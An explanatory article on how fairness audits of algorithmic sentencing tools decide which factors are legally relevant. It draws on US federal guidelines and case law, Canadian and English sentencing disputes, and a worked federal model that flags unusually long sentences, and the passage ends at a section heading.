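# Legally relevant and legally irrelevant factors in fairness audits of algorithmic sentencing tools

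## How sentences are set and what an audit of a sentencing tool compares

An algorithmic sentencing tool is a formula, database or statistical model that gives a court information bearing on a defendant's sentence. A fairness audit of such a tool asks whether it treats similar defendants alike. To decide which defendants are similar, auditors usually sort the recorded facts of each case into legally relevant and legally irrelevant factors. Legally relevant factors are facts that the law allows or requires a court to weigh, such as the conduct in the offence and the defendant's earlier convictions. Legally irrelevant factors, which criminologists also call "extra-legal factors", are facts that should not affect the sentence, such as the defendant's race or the month of the hearing. An auditor who compares defendants with the same relevant facts and still finds longer sentences for one race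 than for another has found a difference that those facts do not explain.

Much of this research concerns the US federal courts, where judges set sentences partly by a numerical calculation. The US Sentencing Commission, which wrote the rules for that calculation, publishes data on individual cases going back to 2002, so outsiders can see most of the numbers that went into a sentence.

### A federal sentence, step by step

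That agency is the US Sentencing Commission, an independent body within the judicial branch. Congress created it in 1984, and it issued its first guidelines in 1987. The Commission's *Introduction, Authority, and General Application Principles* (2025) describes the current procedure, which has two steps. The judge first calculates a guideline range, which is a span of months in prison, and then weighs a list of broader considerations that Congress wrote into the sentencing statute and chooses the actual sentence.

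The calculation starts from the crime of conviction. Each type of crime has its own guideline, which sets a base offence level, a starting score for the seriousness of the crime. Particular features of the crime, such as a weapon, raise or lower the score. So do more general adjustments for the kind of victim, the defendant's role (leader or errand-runner), obstruction of justice, multiple counts, and accepting responsibility. The result is the final offence level, from 1 to 43. Earlier convictions are scored separately in points, which place the defendant in a criminal history category from I to VI. The offence level and criminal history category together determine which of the 258 boxes in a grid applies, and each box gives a sentencing range.

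Suppose a man pleads guilty to possessing 450 grams of powder cocaine with intent to sell it. He kept a pistol with the drugs, and his earlier convictions give him four criminal history points. The prosecutor has brought no separate gun charge, which would carry its own mandatory prison term. Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Offenses Involving Drugs and Narco-Terrorism* (2025), at least 400 but less than 500 grams of cocaine has a base offence level of 22. The pistol adds 2 levels, for a total of 24. The judge accepts that the man has taken responsibility and subtracts 3 levels (the third requires a motion from the prosecutor), so his final offence level is 21. His four points put him in criminal history category III. In the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Table* (2025), the range for level 21 and category III is 46 to 57 months. The amendments that the U.S. Sentencing Commission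 (2026) adopted for 1 November 2026 change neither the cocaine thresholds nor the table.

A few neighbouring boxes show how much each fact is worth. All ranges are in months.

| Final offence level | Category I | Category III | Category VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 (the same man without the pistol) | 30–37 | 37–46 | 63–78 |
| 21 (the case as described) | 37–46 | 46–57 | 77–96 |
| 24 (no credit for accepting responsibility) | 51–63 | 63–78 | 100–125 |

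The pistol raises the bottom of the range by nine months and the top by eleven. The criminal record matters much more. At level 21, a man with the worst record faces a range about twice as high as that of a man with a clean one. The facts also differ in how much judgment they require. A laboratory weighs the cocaine, so any judge would see the same figure in its report, but two judges could disagree about whether the man has sincerely accepted responsibility.

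According to *Flipping the Script on Criminal Justice Risk Assessment* (Meyer, Horowitz and colleagues, 2022), a federal probation officer usually interviews the defendant, calculates the guideline range and recommends a sentence in a presentence investigation report. The prosecution and defence each respond in writing. At the sentencing hearing the judge, who has typically had the case from the start, rules on which guideline provisions apply and sets the range.

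The judge then chooses the sentence. The statute requires the judge to consider the circumstances of the offence, the history and characteristics of the defendant, the kinds of sentence available, restitution to victims, and the purposes of punishment, which include deterrence and rehabilitation. The judge must also avoid unwarranted differences in sentence between defendants with similar records and similar conduct. The sentence must be "sufficient, but not greater than necessary" for those purposes. A judge who goes above or below the range for such reasons imposes a "variance". Until November 2025 the manual also let judges leave the range through a "departure", which had its own list of grounds. Judges were using departures less and less, and the Commission removed them, intending that judges could still rely on the same facts for a variance.

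Federal judges often sentence outside the guideline range. In fiscal year 2025, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *District at a Glance*, federal courts sentenced 66,662 people, and 51.5% of the sentences fell within the range. Another 26.8% were downward variances, and 8.2% were reductions for helping the government investigate or prosecute someone else. Only 4.8% were above the range. The range is a starting point that doesn't determine the sentence, so an auditor who knew only the range would miss much of what judges do.

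### Why the guidelines only advise

The guidelines bound judges for their first eighteen years. The U.S. Supreme Court ended this in *United States v. Booker* (2005), another drug case, which depended on the sort of fact that moved our imaginary defendant up two levels. A jury had convicted Freddie Booker of possessing at least 50 grams of crack cocaine, after hearing evidence that he had 92.5 grams in a duffel bag. With his record, that meant a range of 210 to 262 months. At sentencing, the judge found it more likely than not that Booker had possessed another 566 grams and had obstructed justice. These findings raised the range to between 360 months and life, and the judge, who had to stay within it, gave him 30 years. On the jury's findings alone, he could have received at most 21 years and 10 months.

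Five justices held that this violated the Sixth Amendment right to a jury trial, because a binding rule had raised the sentence based on facts that no jury had found. A different majority, with only Justice Ginsburg in common, chose the remedy. It left the guidelines "effectively advisory" by striking out the provision that made them mandatory, rather than requiring juries to find all such facts.

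Under the remedy, judges still find facts about drug weight, weapons and role on the lower standard of proof, and those findings still determine the range. The range is the starting point and benchmark for the sentence, but the judge may depart from it in either direction. For an audit of federal sentences, this means that unequal treatment could enter both through the findings that determine the range and through the decision whether to follow it.

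### The kinds of tool

Auditors look at four rather different kinds of tool under the one heading.

Risk assessment tools estimate the chance that a person will reoffend. COMPAS, sold by Equivant, is the best known, and the older LSI-R relies on an interview and dozens of variables. Developers designed these tools for decisions about bail, parole and supervision, but Virginia brought risk scores into sentencing in 1994. *A Replacement for Justitia's Scales?* (Donohue, 2019) found that many states had since permitted or required this. Wisconsin's highest court upheld the practice in *State v. Loomis* (2016) but barred judges from relying on the score alone.

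Lookup tools report what courts have done in comparable cases. The main one is the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Judiciary Sentencing Information* (JSIN). The user picks a guideline, a final offence level, a criminal history category and, for drug trafficking, the drug. JSIN then returns the average and median sentence over the last five fiscal years, and how often judges stayed within the guideline range. It leaves the choice of sentence to the judge, and the Commission says the averages are not a recommendation. The law firm Dynamis offers a similar tool, the *Federal Sentencing Explorer*, which covers 805,875 defendants from fiscal years 2014 to 2025 and also lets the user select the court district.

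Models that flag long sentences are meant to identify cases in which a court has been, or is likely to be, unusually harsh. Meyer and colleagues used federal data to build one that predicts, from legally irrelevant factors, who will receive an especially long sentence for a case of that kind. They intended it for defence lawyers and for judges who might want to reconsider a case.

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, can read a description of a case and propose a sentence length in months. An auditor can test a model by giving it the same case twice with one detail changed.

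In 2026 the first two kinds are working tools, while the last two are subjects of research in US courts. The evidence is firmest for JSIN, which more than 16,000 people used in 2025, with nearly 5,000 visits a month, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Annual Report 2025*. The evidence for risk scores is older, since Donohue's survey of state practice dates from 2019, but they have been part of state sentencing for three decades. For language models, the evidence is mostly a lack of reported use. In the Council on Criminal Justice's *Critical Case Studies* (2026), a US task force on AI in criminal justice examined three practical uses (police reports, public defenders' research and the classification of prisoners), none of which involved choosing a sentence. This is weak evidence, because the task force picked its cases as illustrations and judges who use a chatbot need not tell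 anyone.

### Disparity, discrimination, and the meaning of "alike"

In *Research on Sentencing*, the 1983 report of a US National Research Council panel, Alfred Blumstein and colleagues distinguished disparity from discrimination, two words often used interchangeably in ordinary speech. They defined disparity as courts sentencing like cases differently, for whatever reason. Discrimination occurs when a morally or legally objectionable attribute, such as race, is still associated with the sentence after the researcher has adequately accounted for all other relevant variables.

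Disparity and discrimination can each occur without much of the other. If two judges in the same courthouse disagree about how serious cocaine dealing is but both ignore race, their sentences will show disparity. A defendant's sentence will depend partly on which judge hears the case, but neither judge has discriminated. If every judge in a courthouse adds six months for members of one ethnic group, the court discriminates even though its judges agree with each other perfectly.

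Researchers now also use "disparity" for any difference in sentences between groups, whatever its cause, and "unwarranted disparity" for the part that legally relevant factors do not explain. "Direct discrimination" is narrower still and means harsher treatment caused by the decision-maker's response to the group trait itself. Pina-Sánchez, Hamilton and Tennant, in *Estimating Discrimination in Sentencing*, point out that nobody can observe a judge's prejudice or the deliberation it might affect. Researchers therefore infer prejudice from the difference that remains after they account for other factors, so the inference depends on how complete their list of those factors is.

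The definitions all rely on the idea of like cases, so an auditor must decide what makes cases alike. JSIN treats two cocaine defendants as alike if they have the same final offence level and the same criminal history category. It therefore groups our man with the pistol with a man who had no gun but kept a flat for dealing, because the gun and the flat each add two levels. JSIN ignores the district, while the Dynamis tool lets the user count only defendants from the same district. The auditor must also decide how to measure the outcome. When the Commission launched JSIN in 2021, the law firm Carlton Fields objected in *Sentencing Commission Data Tool Is Deeply Flawed* that its averages covered only people who had gone to prison, which excluded the most lenient sentences and made the typical sentence look harsher than it was. JSIN still excludes probation by default, but a filter now lets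 users include it as zero months.

### What adjusting for a factor does

After settling on a list of factors, the auditor adjusts for them, or "controls for" them, by comparing only cases that share the same value of each factor. In an invented example, a court sentences 100 people from group A and 100 from group B for selling cocaine. All of them are in criminal history category III, and each has a final offence level of either 19 or 21.

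| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Level 19 | 80 people, average 40 months | 30 people, average 42 months |
| Level 21 | 20 people, average 50 months | 70 people, average 53 months |
| Everyone | 42 months | 49.7 months |

Before any adjustment, group B's sentences are 7.7 months longer on average than group A's. But most of group B is at the higher offence level, where both groups receive longer sentences. Adjusting for offence level means comparing A with B separately at each level. The gap is two months at level 19 and three at level 21, or about two and a half months averaged over all 200 people. The other five or so months reflect the groups' different offence levels.

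Real cases differ in dozens of respects, and, as Meyer and colleagues note, few sentences share exactly the same set of legally relevant factors. A table that sorted people by every factor would not have enough matching people in each cell, so analysts use regression, a statistical method that estimates how sentences change on average with each factor and then compares the groups as if those factors were equal. The factors included are called covariates. Regression can make comparisons that a table of the same data can't, but it relies on assumptions about how the factors combine.

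Researchers adjust for legal factors because groups may differ in the crimes they commit and in their records, and a raw gap mixes those differences with any unfairness by the court. Pina-Sánchez and colleagues cite studies in which the gap between groups shrank, or disappeared, after adjustment for key legal factors. For a long time the standard advice was to adjust for as many of these factors as the data allowed. This advice assumes that the legal factors are free of the unfairness under investigation. In the invented court, group B has more people at level 21. If that is because more of them carried pistols, the adjusted figure of two and a half months is the better measure of how the court treated them. But if judges were readier to connect a pistol with the drugs when the defendant came from group B, the offence level includes part of the unfair treatment, and adjusting for it removes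 that part from the measurement.

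## What makes a factor legally relevant

Auditors adjust for offence level because federal law makes it a factor in sentencing. Whether a factor is legally relevant depends only on the law that applies in the sentencing court. People often confuse this question with three others: which facts affect sentences in practice, which predict reoffending, and which morally ought to count.

The U.S. Sentencing Commission built its first federal guidelines out of what judges had been doing. *Amendment 836* recounts that the Commission analysed 10,000 presentence investigations to learn which distinctions had affected sentences, and many of those distinctions became rules. But the Commission chose which ones to keep, and when its data showed that judges punished economic crime more lightly than apparently equivalent conduct, it declined to copy them. Likewise, a regression that links a fact to longer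 sentences is evidence of what judges do, but it does not settle what they may do. Otherwise, a court could make a prejudice lawful by acting on it often enough.

Courts may consider the risk of reoffending because one purpose of a federal sentence is to protect the public from further crimes by the defendant. But a fact that predicts reoffending is not automatically a lawful reason for a longer sentence. Young people commit more crime than older people, yet the U.S. Sentencing Commission's last policy statement on age treated youth as a possible reason for a lower sentence, because young people are more impulsive and respond better to rehabilitation.

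Moral relevance is also distinct from legal relevance. Until November 2025, the U.S. Sentencing Commission's manual barred judges from departing from the guideline range because of a disadvantaged upbringing, though many people believed then, as they do now, that a neglected childhood makes an offender less blameworthy. The Commission also did not derive its list of factors from a single moral theory. Some people urged it to scale punishment to blame and harm, and others to choose whatever sentences would best prevent crime. It declined to choose between them, reasoning that both approaches usually lead to the same or similar sentences.

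### What Congress wrote

Federal judges choose sentences using the factors in 18 U.S.C. § 3553(a). One factor, "the history and characteristics of the defendant", covers almost any fact about a person. Another, the need to avoid unwarranted disparities, is much narrower because it covers only defendants with similar records and similar conduct.

Under the statute, courts can compare defendants in two ways. If only record and conduct count, a mother of three and a childless man who have similar records and carried the same amount of cocaine are alike, and a gap between their sentences needs explaining. But their history and characteristics, which the statute also covers, may differ in a way that justifies the gap. The word "unwarranted" allows both readings because it implies that some disparities have good reasons. Congress didn't list those reasons. It told the Commission only to keep the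 system flexible enough for individual sentences when mitigating or aggravating factors call for them.

Section 3661 of the same title provides that "No limitation shall be placed on the information" a court may consider at sentencing about a convicted person's background, character and conduct. The Supreme Court relied on it in *Pepper v. United States* (2011). Jason Pepper, convicted in a methamphetamine conspiracy, had left prison, stopped using drugs and gone to college while litigation over his sentence continued. A policy statement in the manual barred departures for rehabilitation after sentencing. The Court held that a judge resentencing him could consider that rehabilitation anyway, and the Commission withdrew the policy statement in 2012.

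The Commission works under tighter rules, set out in section 994 of title 28 of the U.S. Code. Congress listed eleven facts about defendants, from age and education to criminal history, and told the Commission to use each one only so far as it was relevant, which left the Commission largely free to decide what was relevant. But Congress required the guidelines to be "entirely neutral" as to race, sex, national origin, creed and socio-economic status. When the guidelines recommend prison or the length of a prison term, they must also reflect the "general inappropriateness" of considering education, vocational skills, employment record, family ties and community ties.

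A Senate committee explained in 1983 that this last rule was meant to guard against imprisoning people because they lacked schooling, work or family support. The Commission also applied the rule to people who had these advantages, so a steady job would not ordinarily justify a departure below the range.

None of these limits binds the judge. The Commission wrote that into the manual in 2025, adding that the statute governing judges lets them consider much more about the defendant. When deciding whether to follow the Commission's range, a judge may therefore consider some facts that the Commission may not use to set it.

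The firmest prohibitions on judges come from the Constitution. In *Zant v. Stephens* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld a Georgia death sentence even though one of the grounds for it was invalid. The Court indicated that the result would have been different if Georgia had counted against the defendant something "constitutionally impermissible or totally irrelevant to the sentencing process", such as race, religion or political affiliation.

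### Five classes instead of two

Put together, these rules sort facts into at least five classes.

| Class | Federal examples | Position of the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Required | Offence conduct, criminal history, guideline range | Must consider them |
| Permitted | Age, mental condition, military service, rehabilitation | May give them weight |
| Discouraged | Education, job skills, employment record, family ties, community ties | May give them weight, although the guidelines generally may not use them to recommend prison |
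| Forbidden | Race, religion, political affiliation | Must not count them against the defendant |
| Not mentioned | Citizenship, the month of the hearing, the judge's temperament | No general sentencing statute names them |

The boundaries between these classes are not sharp. A judge who must consider a defendant's history and characteristics must in some sense consider his schooling, so the classes reflect how directly the law addresses a fact and whether it favors or opposes considering it. Socio-economic status is especially hard to classify. The guidelines must be neutral about it, and until November 2025 a policy statement also declared it irrelevant to any sentence. The Commission has since deleted that statement, and the Constitution protects poor defendants much less firmly than racial minorities, so it is no longer obvious what stops a judge from considering a defendant's poverty.

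A factor that the statutes don't mention may be legally relevant or irrelevant. Section 3661 allows judges to consider information about the defendant's background, which arguably includes citizenship. The month of the hearing and the judge's temperament are not facts about the defendant, so the section doesn't cover them. Location is an intermediate case. Congress told the Commission to consider how a community views an offence and how common the offence is there, so a judge in a town with many fentanyl deaths may have a lawful reason to punish dealers more heavily than a judge elsewhere.

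An auditor who must classify every factor as legally relevant or irrelevant can easily place offence conduct and race, but not employment. Suppose that judges give shorter sentences to people with steady jobs, and that white defendants are more likely to have such jobs. Treating employment as relevant and adjusting for it removes that part of the racial gap from the result, while treating it as irrelevant leaves that part in. Section 3553(a) supports the first choice and section 994(e) supports the second.

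### Education, family, citizenship and cooperation

Under this definition, education is legally relevant to the sentence because a judge may weigh it, as with Pepper's college record. It is mostly irrelevant to the guideline range, but a defendant who uses a special skill to commit the crime, such as an accountant who hides stolen money, can receive extra offence levels. The accountant's training could then raise his range and, as evidence of good prospects, lower his sentence.

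The rule on family ties has changed several times. The Commission's policy statement treated them as "not ordinarily relevant" to a departure. A defendant who wanted a lower sentence because his family depended on him had to show that prison would cause a substantial and specific loss of essential care or money, that the loss would go well beyond what prisoners' families ordinarily suffer, that no other programme could reasonably make up for it, and that a departure would be an effective remedy. In 2003 Congress rewrote the statement to exclude family ties as a ground for leniency in sexual offences and certain crimes against children. The statement was removed from the manual in November 2025, so judges now decide how much weight to give family ties under section 3553(a).

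Citizenship is the hardest of the four factors to classify. Congress required neutrality on national origin but did not mention citizenship. Some crimes, such as returning to the country after deportation, can only be committed by a non-citizen, so citizenship is part of the offence. It is not part of a drug offence, and appeals courts in the 1990s disagreed about whether it could still affect the sentence. Non-citizens who face deportation often can't serve part of a sentence in a minimum-security prison or a halfway house. In *United States v. Smith* (1994), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., accepted that this could justify a shorter term, while the court in New York had rejected a similar argument in *United States v. Restrepo* (1993).

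An auditor who adjusts for citizenship accepts that it may be a lawful reason for a different sentence. But citizenship is also a proxy for national origin, meaning a permitted factor that carries information about a forbidden one. A judge hostile to foreigners could produce the same numbers as a judge considering prison conditions.

Cooperation with prosecutors is clearly relevant, even though it changes neither what the defendant did nor his record. Congress told the Commission to reflect it in the guidelines, and the Commission kept it when it deleted almost all the other grounds for going below the range. If two couriers with the same record carried the same load, and one testifies and gets half the other's sentence, the law intends that disparity. The guideline reduction also requires a motion from the government, so whether cooperation enters the calculation depends on the prosecutor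 as well as the defendant.

### Relevance has a date

The Commission may amend the guidelines every year, and an amendment can change whether a factor is legally relevant. Three recent amendments changed how the guidelines treat factors that auditors commonly adjust for.

Before November 2023, a defendant who committed the crime while on probation, on parole, or serving another sentence received two extra criminal history points, known as status points. The Commission had found that these points did little to help predict who would be arrested again. A defendant with seven or more other points now gets one status point, and anyone with fewer gets none. Suppose the cocaine defendant described earlier had convictions worth two points and was still on probation when police caught him. Under the old rule, he would have four points and be in category III, where the range is 46 to 57 months. Under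 the new rule, he would have two points and be in category II, where the range is 41 to 51 months. The Dynamis data span the change, so their category III includes people scored under each rule.

The Commission dealt with acquitted conduct a year later. In *United States v. Watts* (1997), the Supreme Court had allowed judges to count conduct of which a jury acquitted the defendant if they found it more likely than not to have occurred. Vernon Watts had been convicted of a drug offence and cleared of using a gun in connection with it, but the judge still added two levels for the guns in his house. Since November 2024, judges calculating the range have had to leave out conduct of which a federal court acquitted the defendant, unless it also helps to establish the crime of conviction. They may still weigh it afterwards, so acquitted conduct has moved from the required class to the permitted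 class.

The November 2025 change was the broadest. Until then, Chapter Five of the manual contained policy statements that graded offender characteristics much as the five classes do. Race, sex and socio-economic status were "not relevant". Education, employment and family ties were "not ordinarily relevant". Age, mental condition and military service "may be relevant". The Commission deleted these statements, along with nearly all departures, and moved the old text to an appendix as a historical record. Some of the factors remain in the commentary on probation and supervised release, which is supervision after prison.

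The U.S. Sentencing Commission intended outcomes to stay the same, but the text it deleted from the manual had also advised judges to avoid giving personal characteristics "excessive weight" and to use them mainly to choose a sentence within the range. Only data from after the deletion can show whether sentences have changed.

In its next round of amendments, effective 1 November 2026, the U.S. Sentencing Commission deleted 26 of the 298 features of crimes that adjust the offence level (*Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines*, 2026). One was a four-level increase for a violent felon who used body armour in another felony. Courts had not applied any of the 26 in the previous five fiscal years, so their removal should hardly affect an audit. The inflation adjustment will affect audits because it raises the lowest loss threshold from $6,500 to $9,000. A fraud that cost its victims $8,000 used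 to add two levels and now adds none.

In the same round, the Commission proposed in December 2025 a reduction for defendants who make rehabilitative efforts after the offence (Federal Register, 2025). Judges could already weigh these efforts outside the guideline calculation, and the proposal would have made them part of it. The seven amendments that the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2026) adopted in April did not include the reduction.

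Federal judges normally use the Sentencing Guidelines manual in force on the day of sentencing. An auditor who pools cases from several years therefore needs each case's sentencing date to tell which facts were legally relevant, even though most lists of irrelevant factors include that date.

### Relevance has a place

The legislatures of Canada and England have taken nearly opposite positions on whether a defendant's membership of an over-imprisoned group may affect how a court deals with him.

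Since 1996, section 718.2(e) of Canada's Criminal Code has required judges to consider every reasonable alternative to prison for all offenders, "with particular attention to the circumstances of Aboriginal offenders". In *R v Gladue* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the provision applies to Indigenous people wherever they live. The sentencing judge had thought that it didn't help Jamie Gladue, a Cree woman who had pleaded guilty to manslaughter, because she lived in a town and not on a reserve.

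The Court told judges to consider the systemic or background factors that may have helped bring the particular offender before the court, such as poverty, family breakdown and loss of community, and the kinds of sentence that would suit someone of Indigenous heritage. It noted that Indigenous people made up about 3% of Canada's population and 12% of federal prisoners. It also held that the provision does not automatically reduce a sentence, and it left Gladue's own sentence in place.

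Critics called the rule a discount based on race and argued that it unfairly treated Indigenous defendants differently from others who had grown up just as poor. In *R v Ipeelee* (2012), the Court replied that judges must already fit a sentence to the individual's blameworthiness, and that a history of displacement and residential schools, which took Indigenous children from their families, can affect blame. It added that few other defendants share that history, and that nothing in the rule prevents a judge from considering the backgrounds of those who do. This reply is stronger on blame than on equal treatment, because a judge must consider an Indigenous defendant's background but may choose whether to consider that of a poor non-Indigenous defendant.

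The English dispute of 2025 concerned an earlier step, namely what a judge learns about the defendant before choosing a sentence. A pre-sentence report is a probation officer's assessment of why someone offended, what risk they pose and which sentences might suit them. In March 2025 the Sentencing Council, which writes guidelines for the courts of England and Wales, published a revised guideline under which a report would normally be necessary for offenders in any of several "cohorts", including pregnant women, sole carers of young children, and people from ethnic, cultural or faith minorities. The Council had discussed the guideline at 15 meetings, its chairman told the government (Davis, 2025). In Parliament the opposition's justice spokesman asked why the Justice Secretary, the minister responsible for the courts, was enshrining a "two-tier approach to sentencing".

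The Justice Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, also opposed the guideline, but on narrower grounds. In a letter to the Council's chairman, *The Imposition of Community and Custodial Sentences Guideline* (Mahmood, 2025), she accepted that the ethnic disparity in sentences was real. She objected that encouraging reports for one named group and not for another was itself differential treatment by race, which offends the principle of fair treatment before the law and damages public confidence. She thought that nobody fully understood the disparity's complex causes, and that politicians, who answer to voters, should deal with it. Judges could already ask for a report whenever they needed one, so she asked the Council to remove the entire list.

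Davis (2025), in *The Imposition of community and custodial sentences guideline*, replied that a report gives the judge information and does not fix the sentence. It may well count against the offender, for example by making clear that he doesn't understand the harm he caused. Davis argued that judges may know less about minority defendants than about others, and that knowing more helps them avoid ethnic differences in outcome. The Council also had evidence that courts were failing to request reports they needed. Davis conceded that a guideline would deserve criticism if it made prison less likely simply because of someone's ethnicity, but he denied that this one did.

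Both sides agreed that ethnicity should not change the sentence, but they disagreed about whether it could be a reason to find out more. Lord Phillips, who had chaired the Council's predecessor, supported the Council in the House of Lords. In Hansard's *Sentencing Council Guidelines* (2025), the official record of the debate, he said that minority defendants appeared to be receiving more severe sentences and that the Council existed largely to promote consistency.

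The Council refused to revise the list, and Parliament overrode it with an Act that became law on 19 June 2025. The UK Parliament's *Sentencing Guidelines (Pre-sentence Reports) Bill* (2025) bars guidelines on pre-sentence reports from including anything "framed by reference to different personal characteristics of an offender". It gives race, religion or belief, and cultural background as examples. Courts can still order a report in any individual case. The Council may still advise them to consider an offender's personal circumstances, according to the government's fact sheet, *Sentencing Guidelines (Pre-Sentence Reports) Bill* (2025).

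The Act thus depends on distinguishing characteristics from circumstances. Westminster Brief's *Sentencing Guidelines (Pre-sentence Reports) Bill* records peers' complaints during the debates that ministers had not defined "characteristics". Canada's code deliberately combines the two by directing judges to consider the circumstances of a named group. California's Racial Justice Act lets defendants use racial patterns in similar cases to challenge a sentence.

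The same statistical result can mean different things in different courts. Suppose an auditor finds that defendants from an ethnic minority go to prison less often than others with the same offence and criminal record. In England and Wales, no rule makes ethnicity a reason for the gap, so the auditor would look for another lawful explanation and, if there were none, call the gap unwarranted. If the court is Canadian and the defendants are Indigenous, the gap may be what Parliament intended, or it may be smaller than the law requires. The auditor can't tell which from offence and criminal record alone, because *Gladue* made other facts relevant, such as a grandparent's years in a residential school, and sentencing data seldom include them.

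## How analysts sort the variables: a worked case from US federal courts

An auditor with thousands of cases has to apply these legal distinctions to the columns of a dataset. Meyer and colleagues, who built the model for flagging long sentences mentioned earlier, described how they did this in enough detail to follow step by step. They took the records of 57,080 sentences that federal judges imposed in 2016 and 2017 and listed the legally relevant factors, X, and the legally irrelevant factors, Z. They used only X to identify unusually long sentences, then only Z to predict who would receive one.

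If X contains every factor that may lawfully lengthen a sentence, and judges treat like cases alike, Z should not help predict sentences. Z did have some predictive power, and it is hard to tell whether that is because judges treated like cases differently or because X is incomplete.

### The data

The study used JUSTFAIR, a public dataset that links federal sentences to the judges who imposed them. The Sentencing Commission's files don't name the judge, so Ciocanel, Topaz and colleagues (2020) worked out the names by merging five public sources. They started with 1,265,688 of the Commission's records and looked for each one in a second federal database, which contains docket numbers. Because the two databases share no case number, they matched cases on the court district, the month and year of the sentence, the prison term, the fine and the length of probation, and kept a case only if exactly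 one record matched. They used the docket number to find the judge's initials in the courts' online records system, then found the names in Wikipedia and an official directory. The final dataset has 595,850 cases. When they checked 157 of these by hand, 154 had the right judge.

More than half of the original cases dropped out, and not at random. The online records for the Southern District of Texas, which includes Houston, and the Northern District of Illinois, which includes Chicago, don't show judges' initials, so JUSTFAIR has no cases from either. The matching rule also tends to discard ordinary sentences. If a court gives two people 60 months with no fine and no probation in the same month, neither has a unique match, so both drop out. A person who gets 67 months probably stays in. The study therefore looked for unusual sentences in a sample that was missing many ordinary ones. Meyer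 and colleagues acknowledge the sampling problem, though they consider it less serious than in bail data, which show only how released defendants behaved.

To build JUSTFAIR, Ciocanel and colleagues also reduced the 2,384 variables common to the Commission's yearly files to 163, mostly by requiring that at least a quarter of a variable's values were present. This removed some facts about each case before anyone asked whether they were legally relevant.

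### The two lists

The table combines the factors that Meyer and colleagues describe in their text with others that appear only in the appendix, such as detention before sentencing.

| Relevant list (X) | Irrelevant list (Z) |
|---|---|
| Criminal history | Defendant's race, ethnicity, age, sex, citizenship and education |
| Offence: number of counts, number of different statutes, any charge for using a gun in a drug or violent crime | Judge's race and sex, party of the president who appointed the judge, whether the judge took office before *Booker* |
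| Guideline calculation: the range, base offence level, credit for accepting responsibility, extra levels for an official victim, which guideline applied, which year's manual | Judicial district and circuit (the regional group of districts that shares an appeals court), month and year of sentence |
| Minimum and maximum sentence set by statute | Plea agreement, how the case ended, detention before sentencing, whether the Commission received certain documents |

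The team sorted the variables by reading the Commission's codebook and asking, in effect, whether the guideline calculation would use each fact. Facts about the offence and the criminal record met this test, so the team put them in X. The 2017 edition of the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Variable Codebook for Individual Offenders* lists the variables alphabetically, with the court document each one comes from and the meaning of its codes, but users must judge legal relevance themselves.

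Four people made the decisions: a doctoral student in statistics and public policy, a computer scientist, the head of analytics at the American Civil Liberties Union, and the director of the Idaho Justice Project, an advocacy group. "We used our judgment," the same four wrote a few months later in *Algorithms Have Potential To Reduce Sentencing Disparities*, a piece for lawyers (Horowitz, Lum and colleagues, 2022). They call the tool undemocratic for that reason and think any wider use would need a public process first.

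The test is easy to apply and fits the guidelines well, but the guidelines are only part of the law. It puts the required class of facts in X and the other four classes described above in Z, so race (forbidden), age (permitted) and education (discouraged) are on the same list. Meyer and colleagues write that the factors in X are those a judge could fairly or legally consider, but section 3661 lets a judge consider a defendant's age and education too. They also describe the factors in Z as not pertinent to the charge, but X includes a defendant's earlier convictions, which are not pertinent to the charge either.

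The lists are better read as a view of what ought to matter. The team's stated ideal is that people who differ only on Z would receive the same sentence. Many people share that ideal, but Congress didn't enact it in that form, and an auditor who uses the lists also adopts the ideal.

The year of the manual is in X, and the year of the sentence is in Z. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's codebook warns that judges in a single fiscal year sentence people under several editions of the manual, so separating the two years lets the analysis distinguish a change in the law from a difference in dates.

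### Which sentences count as long

No court record marks a sentence as too long, so Meyer and colleagues had to construct that label before they could predict it. Their first model, the sentence-length model, estimates what courts usually do in cases with given relevant facts:

Y(x) = f(x) + s(x)ξ

Here x is one defendant's values on the relevant list, Y(x) is the sentence in months, and f(x) is the average sentence for defendants with those values. The standard deviation s(x) measures how widely their sentences spread around that average. The last term, ξ, is a random number from a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1.

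The model uses decision trees, which divide cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the offence level is above 20. It adds many small trees to estimate the average, f, and multiplies others to estimate the spread, s. This method doesn't require each extra offence level to add the same number of months, and it allows sentences to vary more in some kinds of case than in others. The team capped all sentences at 540 months (45 years) and counted life imprisonment as 540 months, so that a few very long sentences wouldn't dominate the estimates.

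The model flags a sentence as "especially lengthy" if it is longer than about 90% of sentences in cases with the same relevant facts. On a bell curve, 90% of values lie below the point 1.28 standard deviations above the average, so the rule is to flag a sentence when

Y(x) > f(x) + 1.28 s(x)

The formula printed in the paper mistakenly multiplies s(x) by the inverse normal function at α = 0.1, which is −1.28. A threshold that far below the average would flag about nine in ten sentences. The text describes the upper bound of the interval, which corresponds to 1 − α, and the share of sentences flagged confirms that the team used that bound.

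Suppose courts give an average of 60 months for one set of relevant facts, with a standard deviation of 12. The threshold is 60 + 1.28 × 12, or about 75 months. For a minor offence with an average of 6 months and a standard deviation of 2, the threshold is about 8.6 months. A ten-month sentence for the minor offence is therefore especially lengthy, while a 70-month sentence for the serious one is not, even though it is ten months above the average. If the model had used a standard deviation of 12 for both, it would have flagged a sentence for the minor offence only above about 21 months.

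The model uses the guideline range, among other facts, to work out the threshold, and it flagged sentences above, within and below the range. A sentence below the range can be flagged when judges routinely go below it. The man with the cocaine and the pistol had a range of 46 to 57 months. If judges gave such defendants an average of 36 months, with a standard deviation of 6, the threshold would be just under 44 months, and a sentence of 45 months would be flagged even though it is below the range.

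The team fitted the model on 80% of the cases and tested it on the other 20%. On the test cases the adjusted R-squared was 0.89, so the relevant factors accounted for about 89% of the variation in sentence length. This is a good fit, but long sentences contribute most of the squared differences in months, so the figure is a poor measure of how well the model separates, for example, probation from six months in prison.

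The model flagged about 6% of sentences instead of the intended 10%. Meyer and colleagues attribute this to a slight overestimate of the spread. If sentences followed a bell curve, the estimated standard deviation would have to be about a fifth too large to produce that result. Sentences bunch at round numbers and can't fall below zero, so the bell-curve assumption may also contribute. The longest guideline ranges had a higher share of flags, probably because of the cap.

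### Predicting the flags

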